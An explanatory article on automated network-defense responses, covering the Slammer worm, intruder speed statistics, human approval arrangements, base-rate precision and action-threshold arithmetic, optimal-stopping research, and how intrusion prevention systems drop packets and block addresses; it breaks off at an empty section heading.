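# Automated response in network defense and how far it acts without human approval

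## Why some network defenses act before a person can

Automated response in network defense is any action that software takes against a suspected attack without waiting for a person to approve it. The software may drop a packet, move a suspect file to a place where it cannot run (quarantine), block nearly all of a computer's network traffic (isolation) or disable a user's account. It works alongside analysts, who review security alarms, usually in a security operations center (SOC). Automated response is attractive because it is fast, but the software is sometimes wrong. A false positive is a legitimate event that the defense treats as an attack, and acting on one harms someone who was only logging in or sending a file. Such harm to legitimate users, devices or services is called collateral disruption.

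Automated defenses differ greatly in how much the software decides. The simplest apply a fixed rule, such as dropping every packet that contains a certain string of bytes. The most elaborate give a large language model software tools and let it choose each step. People in the field disagree about whether automated defense is still limited to small actions that do little damage when they go wrong, or now includes open-ended decisions that interrupt legitimate work.

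### One cycle of defense

Suppose that at two in the morning an employee's laptop starts trying to connect to several hundred other machines on the company network. A sensor detects this, either a device on the network or an endpoint agent, which is security software installed on the laptop. The defense then has to determine whether the activity is an attack, and may do so by comparing the traffic with a signature (a fixed description of a known attack) or with the laptop's normal behavior. It can then request more information, block these particular connections, or isolate the laptop. A firewall or the endpoint agent carries out the chosen action. The restriction has to end once someone has cleaned the laptop or the alarm turns out to be false, for instance because the employee was running a legitimate inventory tool. An intrusion prevention system blocks the activity as well as raising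 the alarm, while an intrusion detection system only raises the alarm.

When people decide how to respond, the middle of this cycle takes most of the time. Badlani and Bansal (2026), writing as practitioners who have built such systems, list the steps between alarm and action in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*. An analyst sorts the alarm by urgency, gathers context from several consoles, judges the severity and escalates to someone senior, who must approve before anything happens to the laptop. They cite a survey by the security vendor Vectra AI in which 1,450 practitioners reported an average of 2,992 alarms a day, 63% of which nobody addressed. They also borrow the fighter pilot John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop, and argue that a defender has already lost if the attacker completes the loop while the defender is still deciding. That claim is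 too strong for most intrusions, as the published times below suggest, but it is literally true for one kind of attack.

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human control. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak from traffic logs, including logs from unused blocks of internet addresses that should receive no legitimate traffic. They found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they treat as a lower bound.

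*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a technical report by the same group, gives the doubling time that writers usually quote: 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one, for the first minute only. Early on, each infected machine compromised about seven others a minute, or one roughly every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines would grow more than a hundredfold in a minute and go from one to 75,000 in about sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes. The actual spread took longer because the worm congested the networks it travelled over. After roughly three minutes it was sending more than 55 million probes a second across the internet, and many links had no spare capacity.

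Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, addressed to UDP port 1434. A port is a number that tells a machine which service a packet is for, and UDP is a protocol that lets a sender transmit without waiting for a reply. Slammer could therefore send packets as fast as the infected machine's connection would carry them. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for an answer, and its population doubled every 37 minutes.

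Network operators reacted quickly, and within an hour many sites were filtering all traffic to port 1434. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the worm's spread, because almost every susceptible machine had been infected long before the first filter went up. They estimated that if the worm had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days. They concluded that administrators could not conceivably respond to threats this fast and that worm defenses had to become automatic.

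The paper also gives a reason for caution about automatic filtering. Slammer was an ideal target for a filter because it was easy to recognize and used a port that carried little else of importance, so blocking that port stopped almost nothing but the worm. Moore and colleagues thought that the same kind of filter could have done more harm than the worm if Slammer had used port 53, which carries the internet's name lookups, or port 80, which carried ordinary web traffic. They established that people were too slow, but not that software would have judged correctly. An automatic filter would have had to recognize the worm within a minute or two of its first appearance, on little evidence, and then act everywhere at once.

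### How fast human intruders move

Most intrusions are carried out by a person who gets in with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw, looks around, moves from the first machine to others, and then steals data or encrypts it for ransom. Nearly all published figures on how long this takes come from companies that sell protection against it, and each company counts only the intrusions its own staff saw.

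The most familiar measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, which the US security company CrowdStrike introduced in 2018 and defines as the time between first access and movement to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average was 48 minutes a year earlier and 1 hour 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report (Columbus, 2026). ReliaQuest (2026), a competitor, reports an average of 34 minutes for the same movement and a fastest case of four minutes.

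The two vendors nearly agree on the average but differ about ninefold on the record, as expected, since a record depends on a single incident. The 27-second case is good evidence that such speed is possible, but poor evidence of what defenders usually face. Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026) notes that the average covers only criminal incidents in which CrowdStrike saw the intruder move between machines. It therefore excludes intruders who never got past the first machine, perhaps because someone stopped them.

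Other vendors measure different intervals. Sophos (2026) reports that intruders took 3.4 hours to get from first access to Active Directory, the Microsoft service that holds an organization's accounts and permissions. That figure is a median, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026), so half the intruders took longer. In the fastest cases seen by Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes, while CrowdStrike describes an intrusion in which the theft began within four minutes. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives a median of 22 seconds for one criminal group to hand its access to another. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers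 are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Half an hour is enough for a person to act if that person is awake, is looking at the right alarm and has the authority to cut a machine off. Often one of these conditions isn't met. Sophos calls ransomware a firmly off-hours activity. In September 2026, intruders broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers. According to the institute's timings, as Columbus reports them, detection took 19 minutes, the first response another 19 hours, and containment nine hours more. Most of the delay came after detection, though a company with a night shift would surely have done better, since the volunteers had to assemble in person. CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and remedying it in sixty, but one of its senior vice presidents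 now calls that rule "kind of dead". The company is also giving up breakout time, because its executives think attacks run by AI agents leave no gap to measure.

How much time automation saves is harder to establish. ReliaQuest, which sells automated response, claims that organizations using automation can contain a threat within four minutes, compared with up to 16 hours by hand. This compares a good result for automation with the worst result for manual response.

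For many intrusions, the speed of response hardly matters because they go undetected for days or months. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between the start of an intrusion and its detection, and 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who are hired under false identities. Sophos, with a different set of customers, finds a median of three days. Until detection, there is no alarm for a person or software to act on. The case for automated response therefore rests on attacks that are both fast and noticed early: worms, ransomware attacks in which the intruders trip an alarm on their way in, and denial-of-service floods, some of which are over in minutes.

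### Three places for the person

A person can stand in one of three places relative to an action. To return to the laptop at two in the morning:

- **Approval first.** The software prepares the isolation order and waits. Nothing happens to the laptop until an analyst agrees. Engineers call this having a human in the loop.
- **Power to stop.** The software isolates the laptop at once and tells an analyst, who can lift the isolation while it is in force. This is a human on the loop.
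- **Review afterward.** The software isolates the laptop, and perhaps releases it again, and someone reads the record the next morning or the next month.

Automated response covers the last two arrangements. When an action takes effect in milliseconds, an analyst who has the power to stop it can only shorten the harm. That power is useless if the analyst misses the notice among 3,000 others. A single product can use all three arrangements, for example by requiring approval for servers but not for laptops.

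Badlani and Bansal propose sorting actions by how hard they are to undo if the software was wrong, rather than by how serious the alarm looks. This difficulty depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. Revoking a user's credentials, for example, is easy to undo if a system reissues them automatically, but much harder if the user must file a ticket and wait two business days. The principle is sensible, but none of the actions they assign to software would stop an intruder. The software sorts alarms, looks up background and correlates logs, while isolating production machines, blocking network segments and revoking privileged credentials are left to people. The actions that would have delayed Slammer, or a ransomware crew half an hour into its work, all require approval. The scheme shortens the wait for that approval by giving the analyst a better-prepared case, but does not remove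 it.

In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Paul Nguyen, who runs the identity-security startup Permiso, explained organizations' reluctance to automate disruptive responses with the example of an analyst who takes down the chief executive's email and then worries about getting fired. In the same article, Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks said he would fully automate responses to known threats and leave new ones to people. Both men sell security products. Still, Fink's approach has an advantage over considering only whether an action can be reversed, because it takes into account the strength of the evidence as well as the harm the action could cause.

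### Four questions for any mechanism

A packet filter and a language-model agent have almost no mechanisms in common, but we can compare them by asking what evidence triggers the response, what the response may do, how many devices or users it can affect, and how it ends.

The filters against Slammer are a convenient first case, even though people installed them by hand. Each filter treated a packet addressed to UDP port 1434 as evidence of the worm and dropped it. The filter covered everyone behind the router but affected only their traffic to that one little-used port, and it stayed in place until an administrator removed it. The same filter on port 80 would differ only in reach, affecting everyone who wants to read a web page instead of almost nobody.

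A defense is narrow when it acts only on specific evidence, can take only a few preset actions, can affect only a limited number of devices or users, and imposes restrictions that expire or are easy to lift. Loosening any of these conditions makes it broader. A product that isolates one laptop on vague evidence has limited reach but doesn't meet the first condition. If a product isolates every machine on which it finds a particular malicious file, its evidence is good, but it can isolate any number of machines unless someone has set a cap.

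An automated defense can fail in two ways. It can work as designed but make a mistake, and the harm then depends on how much the action disrupts and how soon somebody notices and reverses it. It can also break. An intrusion prevention device, for example, sits in the path of the traffic, and if it loses power or its software crashes, it either lets everything through without inspection (failing open) or stops everything (failing closed). Failing open keeps the organization running but lets an attacker who can crash the device get past it, while failing closed keeps the attacker out but turns an ordinary crash into an outage. Which is safer depends on whether the organization would suffer more from an hour without protection or an hour without the network. A restriction can also stay in place too long because the system that should have lifted it has stopped working.

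Disconnecting an office laptop is a fairly mild measure, since it deletes nothing and one command undoes it. A hospital server, however, may hold the drug orders and laboratory results for every ward. If a defense disconnects it, the data remain intact but nurses cannot read them, and staff have to use paper and the telephone. Restoring the connection takes a moment but cannot undo hours of delay in a patient's treatment. Disconnecting a factory controller, a small computer that opens valves or runs motors, cuts its link to the operators' screens. It may then keep following its last instructions while nobody can see or correct it, or it may halt the machinery, which can ruin a batch or damage equipment. The plant's engineers will know which to expect, but a security product that watches network traffic usually lacks that information.

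The Slammer worm shows some of the harm a lost network connection can cause. It carried no destructive code and altered no records, but data-entry terminals for the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington, failed, as did part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and airlines canceled flights. Moore and colleagues traced the large majority of such disruptions to infected machines that flooded their own sites' links or crashed the network equipment, which cut off healthy computers nearby.

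## When acting on an uncertain alarm does more good than harm

Whether software should cut off a laptop or a hospital server depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be right. That likelihood is the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that concern real attacks, not the share of attacks it catches. Even a very good detector can have low precision.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

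Suppose a network produces one million events a day (connections, logins, file openings) and 20 of them are part of attacks, a base rate of 20 in a million. A detector flags 99% of the attack events and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. On an average day it raises about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is about 2%.

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm:

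P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(alarm) is the sum of two terms. True alarms contribute P(attack) × P(alarm | attack), here 0.00002 × 0.99, or about 0.00002. False alarms contribute P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack), here 0.99998 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The false-alarm term is about fifty times as large because legitimate events are much more common than attacks.

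Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the theorem to security alarms. He imagined an office with a few tens of workstations that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. That gives the same base rate of 20 in a million. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the condition is.

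The table below keeps the base rate and the 99% detection rate fixed and varies only the false-positive rate.

| Legitimate events flagged | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 66% |
| 2 in 10 million | 0.2 | 99% |

This detector would have to raise no more than one false alarm every five days to reach a precision of 99%, the confidence figure that Microsoft gives for its automatic disruption of attacks. Catching all 20 attacks instead of 99% of them would hardly help, because precision would rise only from 1.94% to 1.96%.

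Axelsson wanted a detector that caught 70% of intrusions while flagging no more than one legitimate event in 100,000, and he compared this standard with the few published tests of his day. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher. Detectors that flagged unusual behavior did worst. The best signature-based detector came close to the standard, though it was tested on simulated traffic. Those products are long gone, and Axelsson admitted that his base rate was an assumption, but the arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

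He also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. Nobody had studied this for computer security, so he turned to research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. An analyst who faces a thousand false alarms a day will start to ignore them, but software that acts on every alarm would carry out a thousand wrong actions.

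A second check can greatly raise precision. If another detector with the same error rates examines only the 1,020 flagged events, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it passes about 20 true alarms and one false alarm, for a precision of 95%. But independence is hard to get. The inventory tool that contacts hundreds of machines at two in the morning looks like an intruder to a network sensor, and may also look like one to the endpoint agent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should study false positives as closely as true ones. That would at least show which mistakes two detectors share.

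### The action threshold

A 2% chance of an attack can be high enough to act on. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false, because standing outside for ten minutes is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught in a fire.

Let p be the probability that the alarm concerns a real attack. Let D be the damage that the response averts if the attack is real, after subtracting any harm that the response does even then. Let C be the cost of a wrong block. The expected benefit of acting is p × D and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so acting is better than doing nothing when p × D > (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, this gives the action threshold:

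p > C / (C + D)

Only the ratio of C to D matters. If a wrong block costs as much as a correct one saves, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that isolating the office laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, and isolating it during a real attack prevents $20,000 of damage. The threshold is 200/20,200, just under 1%, so even the alarm with 2% precision justifies isolation. For the hospital server, suppose that an attack left alone would cost $1 million, and that disconnecting the server costs $250,000 in delayed treatment and extra staff time whether or not the attack is real. Then C is $250,000, D is $750,000 and the threshold is 25%. Disconnecting the server on an alarm with 2% precision would do far more expected harm than good.

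A milder response to the same alarm may still be worthwhile. If the software could block only the server's connections to unfamiliar outside addresses, costing $5,000 when the alarm is false and averting $500,000 of damage when it is real, the threshold would fall back to about 1%. The main argument for keeping automated responses narrow is that evidence too weak to justify a large action can still justify a small one.

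The laptop result depends on whether the 20 attack events are separate attacks. Isolating a laptop on each of the 1,000 false alarms would cost $200,000 a day. If the events are separate attacks, the responses save about $400,000, which is more than the false alarms cost. If they come from only two intrusions, as in Axelsson's office, the responses save $40,000, and the policy costs far more than it saves unless the false alarms also cluster on a few machines. D therefore has to be the damage averted by each action, not by each flagged log record. The formula also assumes that total cost rises in proportion to the number of actions, but a thousand isolated laptops would overwhelm a help desk that can restore fifty a day.

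The p in the formula must also be a real probability. Many products score each alarm, but a score of 90 out of 100 means a 90% chance of attack only if nine in ten past alarms with that score were attacks, on a network with a similar base rate of attacks.

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) brought cost-based reasoning from fraud detection to automated response. In fraud detection, a credit card company lets a suspicious purchase through if investigating it would cost more than the purchase. Lee and colleagues gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost on a relative scale. A remote attack that wins full control of a machine has a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 60, so the software responds. A simple scan for open services has a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5, so the software only logs it.

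Their decision rule doesn't include the probability that the detector is right. Once the detector names an attack, the software responds if the damage cost is at least the response cost. They include a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity, but they use it to score a detector afterward rather than to decide whether to act. They suggest giving a wrong block the same cost as a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, which is 30 on their scale, since a legitimate user loses access either way. With C = 60 + 30 and D = 100 − 60, the threshold for the remote attack is 90/130, or 69%. By that reckoning, responding to every such alarm would often be a mistake.

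Lee and colleagues multiply both damage and response costs by the importance of the machine, which they set at five for a firewall, four for a web server, and one for a Windows desktop. The threshold for acting is therefore the same for a firewall as for a desktop. This is too simple, because a wrong disconnection does much more harm, relative to the damage a correct one would prevent, for the hospital server than for the laptop. They present the principle as their contribution, not the particular numbers. They also warn that damage and response costs may not fit on one scale. It would be hard, for example, to put a dollar figure on delayed treatment.

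They tested the rule on simulated military network traffic from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Responding only when the damage cost was high enough reduced the total cost by about 9% compared with responding to every detected attack. They found no strong link between a detector's error rate and its total cost, since a detector that makes slightly fewer mistakes may miss the more damaging attacks.

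### Waiting for more evidence

The action threshold comes from comparing acting now with never acting, but the software can also wait. Another half minute of traffic may show that the laptop is running an inventory tool, or that malware on it has begun copying itself onto other machines. If the attack is real, the damage grows in the meantime. An alarm slightly above the threshold may therefore be worth watching longer, provided that good evidence is coming and the delay will do little harm. A thirty-second delay matters much less with an intruder who needs half an hour to reach a second machine than it did with Slammer. Holding an action until an analyst approves it is also a form of waiting.

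Mathematicians study such choices in the theory of optimal stopping. Observations arrive one after another, and someone must decide when to take a step that ends the process, such as accepting an offer for a house. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), Hammar and Stadler applied this theory to a network whose defender can only block all outside access. Blocking ends any intrusion but also cuts off every customer.

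Time in their model runs in steps of 30 seconds. An intrusion begins at a random step, and the defender cannot see it directly. After each step the defender sees the number of severe alerts, less severe alerts and login attempts, and updates a belief b, the probability that an intrusion has begun. First, b rises to allow for the chance q that an intrusion started during this step:

b′ = b + (1 − b) × q

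Then Bayes' theorem takes account of the new counts. If they are r times as likely during an intrusion as during normal operation, the updated belief is:

b = r × b′ / (r × b′ + 1 − b′)

Hammar and Stadler set q, the chance that an intrusion begins at each time step, to 20%. If b, the estimated probability that an intrusion is under way, starts at 0, a reading that is four times as likely during an intrusion as otherwise raises it to 50%, and a second such reading raises it to 86%.

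The defender earns 10 points for each step of normal service and 100 for blocking an intrusion. It loses 100 for blocking before an intrusion has begun and 100 for each step under intrusion. Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy is to keep the service running until b reaches a fixed threshold, then block. This threshold serves the same purpose as C/(C + D), but it also accounts for future evidence and future damage. It has no comparably simple formula, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a program runs through many simulated intrusions and adjusts its policy toward whatever scored well.

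The learned policy relied on accumulated counts rather than computing b, and became very likely to block once the total number of alerts passed about 130. Blocking at the first alert was too early in 80% of the simulated runs. Always blocking at the sixth step, just after the average start of an intrusion, was too early in half of them.

Hammar and Stadler's second paper that year, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, gives the defender up to three actions in a fixed order. The defender first revokes user certificates, which recovers stolen accounts, then drops traffic from addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged, and finally blocks all incoming traffic. Each action has its own threshold, which is never lower than the one before it, so the defender needs at least as much certainty to block all incoming traffic as to revoke certificates. The proof for several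 actions requires that a higher alert count always be stronger evidence of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler considered this reasonable for their measurements, although the alerts from their two stealthier attackers mostly looked like those from normal traffic.

For the tests, the researchers built a working replica of a 31-component network, including web servers, databases and a gateway, and ran real attack tools and automated customers on it. They recorded 21,000 steps, or 175 hours, and used the resulting alert statistics to train policies in a faster simulation. The learned policies stopped nearly all intrusions and rarely acted before one began. They beat both a rule that acted on any alert and Snort, a widely used open-source detection program, which was set to drop suspicious traffic. The policies did less well against the stealthier attackers, because they were more likely to act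 too early. Each evaluation on the replica used only five runs, compared with 500 in simulation.

Several assumptions make the problem easier than it is on a real network. Even in the second paper, where q is 1%, an intrusion begins after 50 minutes on average. That is about fourteen times the rate in Axelsson's office, so an alarm is much more likely to be true. Hammar and Stadler train a separate policy for each attacker, who follows a fixed script, and they know in advance how many defensive actions will stop that attacker. The defender learns when to act but not which action to choose. The model also ends with the final block, so it leaves out the decision to restore service and the harm done by restoring it late.

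They relaxed one of these assumptions in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) by letting the attacker adapt to the defender. The attacker sees everything the defender sees, knows the defender's past actions, and chooses when to start and stop the intrusion. The attacker's and defender's policies improve by playing against each other until neither side can gain much by changing, and the best policies again use thresholds. However, the attacker chooses only the timing and follows a script once inside. Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), extended the approach to other problems, including long-running espionage, and tested the resulting policies on emulated networks. Hammar has since worked with Tansu Alpcan and Emil Lupu on a different method, described in *Incident Response Planning Using a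 Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025).

### When the attacker chooses the alarms

In Hammar and Stadler's game, an unnecessary defensive action counts as a gain for the attacker, but the attacker cannot provoke one because all alerts before the intrusion come from ordinary traffic. Real attackers can often trigger alarms at will, and can use them to make an automated response harm the defender.

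An attacker can forge addresses to make a company's automated defense block legitimate traffic. Every internet packet carries its sender's address, but the sending machine fills in that address and can use someone else's. If the defense blocks any address that seems to be attacking, an outsider can send hostile-looking packets that appear to come from the company's payment processor, and the defense will cut the processor off. The main countermeasure is to block an address only after the sender has shown that it can receive replies there, as it must to open an ordinary web connection. Network operators can also discard outgoing packets whose sender addresses don't belong to their own networks, but this mostly protects other people's networks, so the operators who pay for it get little of the benefit.

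Attackers can exploit account lockouts in a similar way. To stop password guessing, many systems disable an account after a certain number of wrong attempts. Anyone who knows a username can then lock its owner out by failing on purpose, and someone with a staff list can lock out a whole department. Lee and colleagues rated a wrong block as harmful as a denial-of-service attack, and here an attacker can cause that harm with a handful of failed logins. Safer designs slow down repeated guesses instead of disabling the account, or block the machine that is guessing while still letting the owner log in from their usual devices. A lock that expires after a few minutes limits the harm, and requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, makes a guessed password less useful.

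Attackers can also plant content that causes antivirus software to delete or lock an entire legitimate file. The software looks for patterns found in malicious files, and an outsider may be able to get a matching pattern into a mailbox, server log, database or other file that stores text from outside. Quarantine is safer than deletion because an administrator can restore the file. The software can also remove only the matching message from a mailbox, or require stronger evidence before it acts on a file that the computer would never run as a program. Some organizations exempt their databases and logs from automatic removal, but they then have to monitor those places in other ways because an intruder can hide files there.

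In all these cases, the alarm may correctly indicate an attack, but the response has the wrong target. The p in the action threshold must therefore be the probability that this address, account or file is part of the attack, which can be close to zero even when an attack is almost certain. Past precision is a poor guide to this probability, because a system that was right in 99% of last year's blocks made its mistakes more or less at random, whereas an attacker will try to trigger the block that does the most harm.

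An attacker can also exploit the people who handle the alarms. Lee and colleagues describe how a flood of malicious traffic can overload a detector until it loses track of the real intrusion, or bury a response team in reports until the team raises its threshold for acting. Axelsson mentions an old rule among physical security specialists that a burglar should test an alarm during business hours, when the guards are used to false ones. Automated response relieves the overloaded team, but it also lets whoever controls the alarms control the response directly.

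Several precautions help against all of these tricks. The software can require evidence that an outsider cannot easily forge, such as an endpoint agent's record of which program opened a connection. An administrator can list the addresses, accounts and machines that the software may never restrict without approval, set every restriction to expire, and cap the number of actions per hour. These precautions also help real intruders somewhat, since a machine on the protected list is a good place to work from. A cap of twenty isolations an hour would keep an attacker from tricking the software into disconnecting a whole company, but if a worm infected more than twenty machines in an hour, the rest would stay online until someone stepped in.

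## Intrusion prevention systems that drop packets and block addresses

An intrusion prevention system mostly follows instructions that people write in advance. These define what an attack looks like and how to respond, and the software applies them to every packet it inspects. The system can stop an attack when its sensor is inline, which means it sits in the path of the traffic, as a firewall does, and a packet reaches its destination only if the sensor forwards it. A passive sensor receives only a copy of the traffic while the original continues to its destination.

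The usual reference on these systems is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Karen Scarfone and Peter Mell wrote for NIST, the US standards agency, in 2007. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never completed it, and announced in 2022 that it had retired the draft, so the 2007 version remains in place. The basic mechanism is the same as in 2007, although the products have changed.

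### One web request through an inline sensor

In 2001 the Nimda worm broke into Windows web servers by requesting web addresses that contained "cmd.exe", the name of the Windows command-line program. A vulnerable server would run the program and carry out the worm's commands. Suppose an infected machine sends such a request to a company whose web server sits behind an inline sensor.

The two machines first open a connection by exchanging three short packets, which the sensor forwards because they look like the start of any other visit. The request follows. It may be split across several packets that arrive out of order, so the sensor reassembles them using their sequence numbers. Without reassembly, an attacker could send "cmd." in one packet and "exe" in the next, and neither would match a search for "cmd.exe". The sensor can forward the first packet while it waits for the second, because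 a web server cannot act on half a request.

The sensor then decodes the protocol. Web addresses can contain codes in place of letters. For example, %63 stands for c, so a server treats "%63md.exe" and "cmd.exe" as the same name. The sensor has to convert the codes as the server would, which is hard because different web servers can interpret the same request differently, as Scarfone and Mell point out. Decoding also lets the sensor check whether each part of a message is reasonable. A username of 1,000 characters is suspicious if the protocol normally allows 20.

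Finally, the sensor compares the decoded request with its signatures. Suricata, an open-source program that can work as a detection or prevention system, reads rules like the one below. Snort rules look much the same.

```
alert http $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET any (msg:"Request for cmd.exe"; flow:established,to_server; http.uri; content:"cmd.exe"; nocase; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

The part before the parenthesis selects web traffic from outside the company to any machine inside it. The analyst will see the text after "msg" in the alarm. The "flow" condition limits the rule to requests sent to a server over a completed connection, so a sender with a forged address can hardly trigger it. The next three terms search the decoded web address for "cmd.exe", regardless of case, and the last two identify the rule and its version.

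With "alert", the sensor records the match and forwards the request. If an administrator changes that one word to "drop", Suricata records the match and discards the packet and the rest of the connection. The server never receives a complete request, and the sender retries for a while without an answer, then gives up. With "reject", the sensor also sends the sender a reset, a packet that ends the connection. Changing the word to "drop" blocks traffic only on an inline sensor. Cisco's "deny" responses likewise all require a sensor in prevention mode, according to O'Reilly's *When Sensors Detect Malicious Traffic*, an extract from a Cisco exam guide.

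The edit also makes a mistake more harmful. Suppose the company's help site has an article whose address ends in "how-to-repair-cmd.exe". With the "alert" version, an analyst loses a few seconds each time someone reads it. If the rule says "drop", nobody outside the company can open the article. People who try see only a message that the page took too long to respond, so they will probably blame the website.

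After a match, the sensor can also block the source address for a set time, or have a firewall do so. This stops further attacks from the infected machine, including those that no signature describes. However, it also blocks everyone else who shares the address. If an entire office reaches the internet through a single address, one infected laptop can cut off the whole office until the block expires.

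Scarfone and Mell note that network sensors cannot detect attacks inside encrypted traffic, which now includes most visits to websites. The rule above therefore helps only where something else, such as a gateway that handles encryption for the web servers, decrypts the request before the sensor receives it. Otherwise the inspection has to happen on the server itself.

### From detection to prevention

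Early network products mostly watched traffic and raised alarms. Some passive sensors could also try to end a suspicious connection by sending both machines a reset forged to look as if it came from the other. Scarfone and Mell call this session sniping and say it went out of use because a sensor working from a copy of the traffic often can't recognize an attack and get resets to both machines before the attack finishes. Resets also exist only in TCP, the protocol that carries web connections, so they could not have stopped Slammer's single UDP packet.

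The worms of 2001 to 2003 made this weakness hard to ignore. When an attack succeeds with its first packet, only a sensor in the packet's path can stop it. The titles of US government guidance reflected the shift from detection to prevention. NIST published *Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS)* in November 2001 and withdrew it in February 2007 in favor of Scarfone and Mell's guide, which has "prevention" in its title. By then detection and prevention products had largely merged. Administrators could usually turn off a prevention system's preventive features and use it as a detector, and many sensors let them choose a response for each type of alarm.

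### Which signatures may block

A vendor that writes a signature doesn't know what normal traffic looks like on each customer's network. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an organization with 10 types and versions of web server, which people visit with 50 types and versions of browser. Each of the 500 combinations may exchange messages slightly differently, so a signature that is harmless for most of them can still disrupt others.

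Vendors therefore have reason to let only their most reliable signatures block traffic, and to leave the rest as alarms or switched off. Scarfone and Mell recommend that a new product arrive with noisy signatures disabled and those that reliably identify important recent attacks enabled. The installation steps in Trend Micro's *Set up Intrusion Prevention* are more cautious, telling the administrator to select "Detect" as the general behavior, which individual rules can override. *Intrusion Prevention System Signature Management Theory* (Levine, 2019) warns that signatures can also harm production traffic after installation if nobody maintains them.

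An intrusion prevention system's false-positive rate can depend heavily on the network. *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, a Network Computing review from the early years of inline products, tested two of them, NetScreen's IDP 500 and McAfee's IntruShield 4000, at a laboratory at Syracuse University. The reviewers found no false positives on the test bed, where they had generated all the traffic themselves, but initially found many on their live network. The products flagged routine messages between routers, the length of some web headers and messages from AOL's chat program on Apple computers, which seemed to contain a disguised character encoding. Tools that search a network for devices also set off large numbers of alarms, which is a problem for anyone running an inventory tool. Tuning reduced the false-positive rate considerably.

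Those products are more than twenty years old, and Scarfone and Mell thought that error rates had generally fallen by 2007 as vendors combined several methods of detection. It is harder to say how often current systems block legitimate traffic, because published measurements from live networks are hard to find. This is partly because organizations generally don't test blocking on a working network, where the test can disrupt legitimate activity. There was also no standard test method or set of test attacks when Scarfone and Mell wrote. A laboratory can measure how many attacks a sensor stops, but its traffic includes only the kinds of unusual legitimate traffic that the testers thought to include.

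An organization can measure its own false positives before they do any harm. Some sensors have a learning or simulation mode, in which they block nothing but record what they would have blocked. Scarfone and Mell advise starting with a few sensors in a test environment, then moving to the live network with prevention still switched off. Administrators use the results to adjust thresholds, exempt known harmless machines and decide which signatures may block traffic. A rule that would have dropped 200 connections in two weeks, only three of them attacks, has a precision of 1.5% and should probably only raise an alarm. The case for letting it block would be much stronger if 198 of the connections had been attacks.

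The trial has to be long enough to include infrequent legitimate traffic. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month, which a sensor may never observe while it is learning what is normal. A two-week simulation could also miss the job, which could then fail the first time it runs after blocking begins. Tuning also has to continue, because software changes and exemptions go out of date. New signatures should first run on a single test sensor, except in an emergency. That exception is reasonable, but it means a signature gets the least testing when a worm is spreading and many administrators are installing it at once.

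How precise a rule must be before it should block depends partly on the damage that blocking would avert. If the company's web server runs Linux, a request for the Windows program cmd.exe cannot succeed, so dropping it averts no damage. Some sensors have a record of the software each server runs and lower the priority of alarms about attacks that cannot work. Administrators typically configure these sensors to block such attacks anyway, perhaps because the record can be out of date.

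### When the sensor itself fails

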